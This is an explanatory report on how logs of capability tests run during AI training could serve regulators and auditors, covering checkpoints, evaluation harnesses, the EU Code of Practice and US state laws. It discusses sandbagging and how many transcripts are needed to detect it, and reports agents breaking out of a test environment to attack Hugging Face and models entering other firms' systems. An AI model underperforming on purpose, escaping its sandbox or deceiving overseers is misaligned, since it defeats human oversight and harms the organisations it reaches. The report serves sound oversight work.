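# Logs of in-training capability evaluations as evidence for regulators and external auditors

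## Checkpoints, capability evaluations and the logs they leave

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They run some of these tests during training, before anyone outside the company can use the model. Each test produces a file, and the files from one training run make up its evaluation log. Regulators and independent auditors could use the log to learn what the company knew about the model's abilities and when. How useful the log is to them depends on how the company ran the tests, how it kept the files, and whether anyone outside may read them.

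### How a training run produces checkpoints

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the model's output by some measure. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This gives it broad knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant, so they then use examples and feedback in post-training to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the long report of test results the company published with those models on 1 September, describes the same order.

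Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good attempts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The model writes answers or carries out tasks, and a person, another model or a piece of test code scores each attempt. A learning algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. At intervals the developer evaluates the model and decides whether to continue, change the set-up or accept the current model.

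Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). If a machine fails, the run can restart from the last checkpoint. The developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is useful because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the newest one may not be the best. One method in their survey stops a run after its evaluation score falls several times in a row and keeps the strongest earlier checkpoint.

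The checkpoints of a run can branch, because developers also make and test a "helpful-only" version, a model without the safeguards that would make it refuse harmful requests. Product names also do not match checkpoints one to one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them, while the system card uses "Mythos 5.1" sometimes for the final snapshot and sometimes for an earlier, helpful-only one. Outsiders can learn little from a score without knowing which checkpoint produced it.

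### Running a test on a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a complete working model, so a developer can test one copy while training continues on another. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and an in-training evaluation is one that the developer runs on a checkpoint before training finishes.

The simplest kind of capability evaluation resembles a school exam. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a software framework called Inspect for running such tests. An Inspect test begins with a dataset, which is a table of questions, each with an ideal answer or a grading guide. A component called a solver puts each question to the model and handles the reply, and a scorer compares the reply with the target. If the answers are too long or varied for a simple match, another model can grade them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a virology test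 of this kind, with questions that include images. The model scored 0.58, and human experts averaged 0.221 on the same test.

Other tests give the model a task, a computer to work on and tools such as a web search or a command line. The model may take thousands of steps before it submits a result. The software that runs the test is called the harness. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, ends the attempt at a time or cost limit and controls what the model can still see of its earlier work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the software that hosts and grades the test, and calls the tools and prompts around the model the "scaffold". In common use, "harness" covers both.

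The harness affects the score. The cases Kirgis and colleagues collected include tests in which faulty tool use accounted for at least half of the failures, and tests in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A weak result can therefore reflect a weak model or a poor set-up. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, better tools, fine-tuning or more computing time.

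According to Anthropic's September card, the model scored too low on some biological and chemical weapons tests only because it refused to answer. For several of those tests, Anthropic used scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot instead. That is sensible if the aim is to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, but it means the figures come from a model slightly different from the one on sale. Even the helpful-only snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed, on what Anthropic calls a small fraction of tasks.

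### What a test leaves behind

Inspect automatically writes a log file for every test. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the file holds the names of the test and the model, the time of creation, the settings, the overall result, and every question with the model's output, the target answer and the score. The file's name starts with the time, so logs in a folder sort chronologically. Inspect also writes a file when a test crashes halfway, and retrying the test creates a new file and leaves the failed one in place.

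A folder of logs that nobody has tidied contains crashes, restarts and near-duplicates, so an auditor who receives only clean successes should ask where the rest went. People can also tidy results within a single file. Inspect lets a user correct a score later, for instance because the marking program had a bug, and it keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. This history helps honest colleagues follow one another's changes, but it does not stop the file's owner from replacing it altogether.

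The largest part of the record is the transcript, the full text of what the model received, produced and did during the test. For a long task, this includes the model's written reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. Kirgis and colleagues would also record what the grader saw, the rubric it used and its decision. They argue that a bare pass or fail hides how the result came about. A model that repairs a fault in a program may have understood the fault, or it may have copied the repair from the project's change history. Both attempts score as a pass, and a reader can tell them apart only from the transcript.

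A log entry is the stored record of one evaluation of one checkpoint. An evaluation log is the series of log entries for one training run.

### A series of entries against one report

The public normally sees only a single report at release. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a developer runs the same test of hacking skill on five checkpoints, which score 10, 14, 41, 44 and 23 percent. The release report accurately gives the score as 23 percent. Someone with all five scores can also see that the ability appeared suddenly between the second and third checkpoints, and that something after the fourth cut the score nearly in half. If refusal training caused the drop, the model probably still has the skill, and a user who gets around the refusals would have a model that scores closer to 44 percent than to 23.

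Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. But the card reports results for the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise. The same two rules appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. Outsiders therefore see the conclusion and some of the evidence for it, but have to take the trend largely on trust.

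Drops in a series of scores deserve particular attention because they can result from a model deliberately underperforming in later tests, though refusals or a broken harness can also cause them. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots. Another model looked for signs of deliberate underperformance and sent the suspicious transcripts to a researcher, who found no explicit case. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes Anthropic's account, adds that Anthropic's staff also checked by hand where scores had fallen a lot between an earlier checkpoint and a later one, which nobody could have done from the release report alone.

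A series of scores can also mislead if the test changes partway through. Anthropic recently rewrote its virology exam to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56; on the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers differences of this size meaningless, and it is probably right. But an outsider who had the scores without the settings would see one model overtake the other, even though only the exam had changed.

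A release report also leaves out timing, which matters because a model can do harm, or its makers can misuse it, before release. According to a third-party wiki on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version was in use inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026 (*Section 1*), and the card was published six weeks later, on 7 April (*Overview*). The wiki is a secondary source, but this order of events is not unusual. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, requires safeguards for a model that reaches its "Critical" level during development, whether or not the company means to release it. Evaluation results that arrive only at release come too late for such a rule. OpenAI described the rule's practical effect in August 2026, when it said it had determined that its Astra models might have a critical level of skill in cyberattacks, and that a significant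 number of its computing jobs were on hold until they met a stricter security standard.

### What each party wants from the log

The developer is the first to need the log, which helps it spot problems early, decide which checkpoint to keep and show later that it acted on what it knew. It usually tests models according to its own safety policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment.

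A regulator wants to know whether the developer followed the rules, which under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI include assessing risk throughout the model's life. It will also want to reconstruct events after an incident. If a model helped someone attack a hospital in June, the regulator will ask what the March checkpoint could do and who saw its evaluation results.

An external auditor is a person or body, independent of the developer, that uses non-public information to check the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors are needed because published documents leave out the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, and whether the company softened or withheld bad news. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks as the system changes,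 which is another reason to prefer a running log to a single report.

The developer, regulators and external auditors all depend on a record that the developer writes. Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. This isn't suspicious, since the developer has the weights, computers and staff, but it means that the company being evaluated runs the tests, scores them and stores the results.

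### Four questions to ask of a log

A regulator or auditor who wants to base a conclusion on a log needs to know whether the log is complete and unaltered, whether its scores come from the model in question, whether those scores measure the intended capability, and whether outsiders may see the log.

It is hard to tell whether a log is complete without knowing how many entries it should have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' policies, gave one developer zero for frequency because it promised evaluations "on an ongoing basis, including during training" without specifying an interval. Under such a policy, a month without entries breaks no rule, and an auditor can't tell from the log whether any are missing.

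It can be unclear which model was evaluated, even when nobody intends to deceive. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a tool for auditing AI agents that records, for every run, both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, because the same name may not always lead to the same underlying model. Either of the recorded names can still be wrong.

Whether outsiders may see the log depends partly on law and contracts and partly on safety, because a transcript of a model passing a weapons-capability test is itself dangerous to share.

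An authentic log of evaluation scores can still be wrong about what a model can do. Suppose a chemist tests a town's drinking water for lead every Monday for a year. She writes each reading in ink, signs and dates the page, never tears one out and shows the notebook to any inspector who asks. All the readings are a little below the legal limit, but somebody dropped her instrument in January and it has read a third too low ever since. The notebook is genuine and the water came from the right tap, but it contains more lead than the law allows.

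A complete log of an evaluation can still record a wrong result. METR found that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, had led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Tests can also miss a problem because nobody designed them to look for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and that the company paused access as a result. Those failures concerned the model's conduct more than its abilities, but capability tests can miss problems for the same reason. Reading the transcripts as well as the scores is a good way for outsiders to catch measurement errors, and Kirgis and colleagues list the HCAST bug among the faults found through log analysis.

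## What the EU Code of Practice requires developers to record

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on what companies that offer large models in Europe should record in an evaluation log. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the chapter into ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Companies that sign the Code, called signatories, promise to follow them.

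### The law behind the Code

The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. On request, it must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which for the most advanced models include a detailed description of how the provider evaluates the model, with the results, criteria and metrics.

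Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the abilities of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, attack them to find weaknesses, document those attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission expects the Safety and Security chapter to apply to only a few companies.

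Neither article contains a timetable for tests during training. The Code requires each signatory to write one for itself.

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

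Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show, but the drafters state that it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it meets Articles 53 and 55. It must still produce the Annex XI documentation, including evaluation results. If it is based outside the EU, Article 54 requires its European representative to keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. It does not need a schedule of in-training tests or random transcripts, because only the Code requires them. Since Meta has not signed, outsiders must consult Meta's own policy to find out how many entries its log should have.

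Models that were on the market before the duties began on 2 August 2025 have a transition period, as the Arabic news site Arab48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### Trigger points and the number of entries

Under Measure 1.1, each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The Framework must describe and justify the trigger points at which the signatory will run extra, lighter-touch evaluations of a model. Measure 1.2 requires these evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle, which under recital (a) includes development before release. The drafters suggest defining trigger points by time, the amount of computing used in training, stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with what tools. METR (2025) has published an example Framework for a hypothetical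 developer, drawn mainly from this chapter.

An auditor can compare the number of logged tests with the number the developer committed to run. Suppose a developer commits in its Framework to run a hacking test at the end of pretraining and another after every two weeks of post-training. The log of a run with twelve weeks of post-training should contain seven entries for that test, and an auditor who finds five can ask about the other two.

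The auditor also needs the version of the Framework that applied during the run. Signatories may revise their Frameworks, but Measure 1.3 requires a changelog with the version number, the date and the reason for each update. A company that halves its testing partway through a run therefore leaves a dated record of the decision. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of its internal approval. The public gets at most a summary, and Measure 10.2 does not require summaries to include the trigger points.

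The company still chooses how many trigger points to have. The chapter does not require an evaluation of every checkpoint, and it sets no minimum number of tests or maximum gap between them. Trigger points must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A signatory that picked two for a year-long run would have to justify that choice, but the AI Office would have no numerical standard to judge it against.

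If the trigger points in the invented run described earlier fell on the first, third and fifth checkpoints, the log would show hacking scores of 10, 41 and 23 percent. The company would have kept its promise without measuring the fourth checkpoint, where the score was 44 percent.

### Quick tests and full evaluations

Lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, need not meet the chapter's quality rules in Appendix 3. Those rules apply to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before it puts a model on the market.

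In a full assessment, results must be as accurate as the test setting allows and a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Other engineers must be able to repeat the test and get consistent results. Testers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. They need enough time, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases. They also need enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

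Unless an exception applies, the signatory must also use qualified external evaluators. Appendix 3 entitles them to adequate information, including past evaluation results where appropriate. Of all the Code's clauses, this one comes closest to giving outsiders other than the AI Office access to the in-training record.

These rules don't apply to the quick tests. The exemption is sensible, because a company that had to spend a month on every test would test less often. But elicitation in a quick test may not have been serious, so an auditor has to find out how the company ran the test before relying on a low score.

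Measure 1.2 also requires the signatory to use the quick results, along with information from incidents and from monitoring after release, to decide whether to test more widely, test in more depth or run the full assessment. The chapter sets no score at which any of these steps becomes mandatory. The closest substitute is the set of risk tiers in Measure 4.1. For severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each signatory defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things.

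Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. An auditor who has both the log and the Framework can look for the first score that came close to a tier and then check what the company did in the following weeks.

### What the AI Office receives at release

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, but they do not routinely send evaluation results during training. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report first and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it may leave the evaluation results for the full report.

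Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also describe the test tasks and how the signatory ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's capabilities. The signatory must compare scores with human performance where applicable, and across model versions and test settings.

Whether an in-training result belongs in the report depends on the meaning of "relevant" and "version". The glossary's examples of versions include those that a company has fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards, but not earlier states of the same model. The list is not exhaustive, however. In its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission says that different stages of a model's development are not different models. On that view, a result from an early checkpoint at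 least concerns the model in the report.

The 44 percent in the invented run looks relevant on any fair reading, especially if refusal training caused the later drop to 23. Measure 7.3 separately requires developers to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. A company that wanted to leave out the 44 could still argue that a later checkpoint had superseded it. The AI Office probably wouldn't raise the matter, because it wouldn't know the number existed.

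### Five random transcripts

For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A sample can be the whole transcript of a long task. The samples are meant to let readers interpret the results for themselves, but five is very few.

Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately answers badly in 1% of its transcripts. If the AI Office saw five transcripts chosen at random, the chance that none would show this behaviour is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%.

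The same calculation gives the chance of seeing at least one instance for other frequencies and sample sizes:

| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | 5 samples | 50 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Five clean transcripts are weak evidence that a behaviour is rare. If it occurred in 45% of all transcripts, a sample of five would still miss it about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). At the customary 95% confidence level, five clean transcripts therefore rule out only rates of about 45% or more.

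The samples are more likely to reveal a behaviour that occurs in many tests. A Model Report on 20 evaluations would contain at least 100 samples, which gives a 63% chance that at least one shows a behaviour found in 1% of every evaluation's transcripts. But a model might sandbag only on the one test it recognises, and the 95 samples from the other tests would then not show it.

The signatory draws the samples itself, and Measure 7.3 doesn't specify how. It could sample honestly but from the wrong set of transcripts, for example one that leaves out attempts that crashed. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking for the full list of transcripts and the random seed, a number that lets someone else reproduce a computer's random selection.

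Measure 7.3 has two provisions that go beyond the five samples. The signatory must include any particular transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, though this only helps with transcripts that the company has found and judged important. It must also supply a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks for them later, which is the more useful provision. The Office would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts. Anthropic drew 1,000 when it looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, and a sample of that size would contain about ten instances of such a behaviour. The Office could routinely request several hundred transcripts with little effort and without suspecting a problem first.

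### What the developer must keep

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed, up-to-date description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter, including results and strategies, and to provide it to the AI Office on request. They must retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

A description contains much less than a log, and no clause expressly requires a signatory to keep the raw material, such as full transcripts, the scorer's decisions and the harness settings. The duty to supply more samples on request implies that the company still has the transcripts behind its Model Report, but the chapter sets no period for keeping them. A company that had described its evaluations accurately could therefore delete the transcripts a year later without breaking an express rule. The glossary mentions releasing evaluation data and code to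 the AI Office, but only as an example of how to show that results are reproducible.

Measure 10.1 seems to cover the results of lighter-touch evaluations. It applies to evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", which include tests at trigger points, and Measure 1.2 exempts quick tests only from Appendix 3. A company might argue that recital (c) calls for documentation in proportion to the risk. That is a fair reason to describe a quick test briefly, but a weak argument for leaving it out.

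It is less clear whether the chapter covers tests run outside the trigger points. Engineers also evaluate checkpoints for other purposes, such as choosing between two training settings. If one of these tests revealed a dangerous skill, the company could say that it had not run the test under the chapter. It would still have to weigh the result when it judged the model's risks, but the description under Measure 10.1 might not mention it.

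The text is weakest on models that never reach the market. The ten-year retention period begins when a model goes on the market, so it never begins for an abandoned model. One could read the measure as requiring the company to keep records of such a model indefinitely, since the duty to write the description applies whether or not a model is marketed. One could also read it as setting no retention period. A company's lawyers are likely to prefer the second reading, and nothing in the wording clearly rules it out. The same problem arises for a model that the company uses only in-house, because the Model Report is also due only when a model goes on the market.

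Recital (j) of the Code states that information about the causes of a serious incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the incident. The recital concludes that companies need to track and document relevant information beforehand.

Events in summer 2026 support these requirements. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' production systems. A company can review that many runs only if it kept the records before it knew it would need them.

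But the recital only explains the rule in Measure 9.4, which requires signatories to keep information gathered for incident reporting for at least five years. It isn't clear that this rule covers ordinary evaluation transcripts before anything has gone wrong. If an incident occurs, Measure 9.2 requires an analysis of its root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to it, and a company that has deleted its transcripts will struggle to write one.

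### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Even where the Code requires only a description, the AI Office may be able to get the raw logs through the AI Act. Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55. In the text that Better Regulation reproduces, the Commission can also request "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. A transcript that shows whether a provider ran a test properly would qualify, but the Commission could get it only if the provider still has it.

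If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* outlines a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give technical access for these evaluations and how the Commission appoints independent experts. A new evaluation can test the model on the market, but it can't show how an earlier checkpoint scored during training unless the company has kept both the checkpoint and the evaluation set-up.

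These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider risks this fine if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. For outsiders, this matters as much as the retention rules because it gives providers a financial reason not to hand over doctored records.

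The AI Office almost certainly first used these powers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date for the first requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions the post.

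In its requests, the Commission asked about copyright and summaries of training data, and it asked developers of advanced models about safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the questions on evaluations concerned the access that companies gave to external evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Other questions covered model theft and monitoring after release. Neither Nemko Digital nor Mondaq mentions a question about tests during training. The Office seems to have begun with the parts of Appendix 3 that involve outsiders, where it can compare a company's answer with the evaluator's.

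It is also uncertain how binding the requests were. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision, and that it was not public which kind OpenAI and Anthropic received. The companies replied. In Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report of 9 October, Virkkunen names OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients.

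A month later she told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to her, the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and said formal investigations were a possible next step. In the preceding weeks, Hardwareluxx had noted that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

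The AI Office would also need both staff and computing systems to make much use of several hundred transcripts from each evaluation of each model. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on companies' statements alone.

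### Whether the Act reaches tests before release

The summer's incidents happened during tests, which started a dispute about whether the Act applied to them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Several legal experts think this settles the matter in the companies' favour. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. According to Hardwareluxx, they argue that an evaluation inside a closed test environment is testing before market entry, and that a fault in the environment does not change what the company was doing. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission, because Article 3 of the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data on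 an AI system outside the laboratory, and a model breaking out by accident hardly fits that definition.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a different view. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act would become applicable if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Arab48, Virkkunen made the broader claim that the Act's rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Article 55 gives her some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

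The official's argument makes sense as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model that hacked it was on sale. It has weaker support in the text, because Article 2(8) contains no exception for effects on the market. Whether the exclusion applies may also depend on which models were involved. It covers activity before a model's release, so it does not obviously cover a test on a model that customers could already buy. According to ECO, the Commission wants to know which models behaved this way.

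For evaluation logs, the dispute matters less if the model is later released. Article 53 then requires documentation of the model's testing and evaluation results, including those from an evaluation run six months before release. In that case, Article 2(8) mainly affects when the AI Office can demand the record. By the official's own account, the rules would not apply to an ordinary in-training evaluation of an unreleased model that stayed inside its test environment.

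Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to run tests throughout development, and Measure 10.1 requires them to give the AI Office descriptions of those tests on request, with no condition that the model be on sale. But the fines in Article 101 apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code. A signatory that trained a model, found it was very good at hacking, used it only internally and then deleted the evaluation transcripts might well have broken its commitments under the Code, but the Commission would still have to persuade a court that it had broken the law.

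## What US state laws and developers' own policies require

California, New York and Illinois, the three US states with laws on the most advanced models, require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and they fine developers that break it. The EU Code makes each signatory write its own schedule of tests during training, but the state laws don't require a schedule or any test of a checkpoint. Whether a developer must test checkpoints and keep the results depends mostly on what it chose to put in its policy.

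### Which companies and models the laws cover

The three laws share most of their wording. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

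A company can fall under the laws before its model is finished. *California SB 53* (2025), as listed in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The laws are less clear about when the model itself is covered, because they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations.

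A company might plan a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and test a checkpoint a quarter of the way through. That checkpoint has used 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, so on a literal reading it is not yet a frontier model. A regulator could reply that nobody can initiate the training of a frontier model unless the term covers the model from the start. The statutes don't settle the question, but the regulator probably has the better argument, because on the literal reading the definition of a developer would have little effect early in a run.

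### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

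Internal use can begin long before release, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Before a developer uses a checkpoint to write code for its own engineers while post-training continues, its framework should lead it to review that checkpoint's test results. SB 53 does not require testing a checkpoint that stays unused in storage.

When developers deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and the results, along with the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Giving an outside tester access to a checkpoint doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a report.

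Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may set a different schedule if it is reasonable and they notify the office in writing. This is the only regular filing under SB 53 likely to cover an unreleased model. But SB 53 gives the office no express right to the scores or transcripts behind the summary, and the public can't obtain the summary through a records request.

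The record-keeping rule applies only when a developer redacts part of a published document. The developer must then keep the full text for five years. A company that redacted a page of checkpoint scores from its transparency report would have to keep the page and explain why it redacted it, but the rule would not cover scores the company never put in the report.

California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework.

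The last of these matters most for in-training evaluations. If the invented developer whose log lacked two hacking tests had written its testing schedule into its California framework, the missing tests would be a violation. If the Attorney General found out, it would most likely be from an employee, since the company doesn't have to file any document that would show the violation. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a suspected violation, and that should include many of the people who run the evaluations.

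The ban on misleading statements could also apply to a release report that omits results from training. Suppose the report gives a hacking score of 23 percent but doesn't mention that an earlier checkpoint scored 44 percent. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with good reason to think the model had lost the ability could rely on this defence, but doing so would be much harder if the model's helpful-only version still scored 44 percent.

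Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and an in-training test could reveal one. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. An ordinary test of hacking skill isn't designed for that, so a model deliberately failing one to hide its ability might qualify. A developer could object that underperforming on a test doesn't amount to subverting controls, and the text could be read that way. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

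### The rule on test records that New York dropped

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included a duty to keep evaluation records. The bill as introduced, which the New York State Senate publishes, required a large developer to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The developer had to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary of the passed bill by the law firm Hunton, lists the same duty.

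To repeat a test, an outsider needs the tasks, prompts, tools, time and cost limits, and scoring rules. The clause would therefore have made companies keep the harness and much of what is in a good log file. But it covered only tests "used in" an assessment, so a company might have left out tests of an early checkpoint that it had set aside. Its retention period depended on deployment, as the EU Code's ten years do, so it was unclear how it applied to abandoned models. It also concerned only the procedure and didn't require anyone to save the checkpoint's weights, which an outsider would need to check the result.

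The clause never took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment replaces the original article with a text close to California's. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no clause on test records.

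Other provisions that would have helped an auditor were also dropped. The original New York State Senate version required each developer's safety protocol to describe its testing procedure in detail, including how the tests accounted for the possibility that someone might modify the model or run it with more computing power. The protocol's rules had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. That version also let the Attorney General see the unredacted protocol on request.

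The amended Act has none of this and keeps only California's five-year rule for redacted material. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also lacks the third-party audit and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The whistleblower protections might have brought missing records to light.

The old clause required developers to keep the records, not to publish them. Companies reasonably worried that instructions for repeating a biological weapons test would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but secure storage would have addressed most of that worry. Replicable records would also have been useful to any later investigator.

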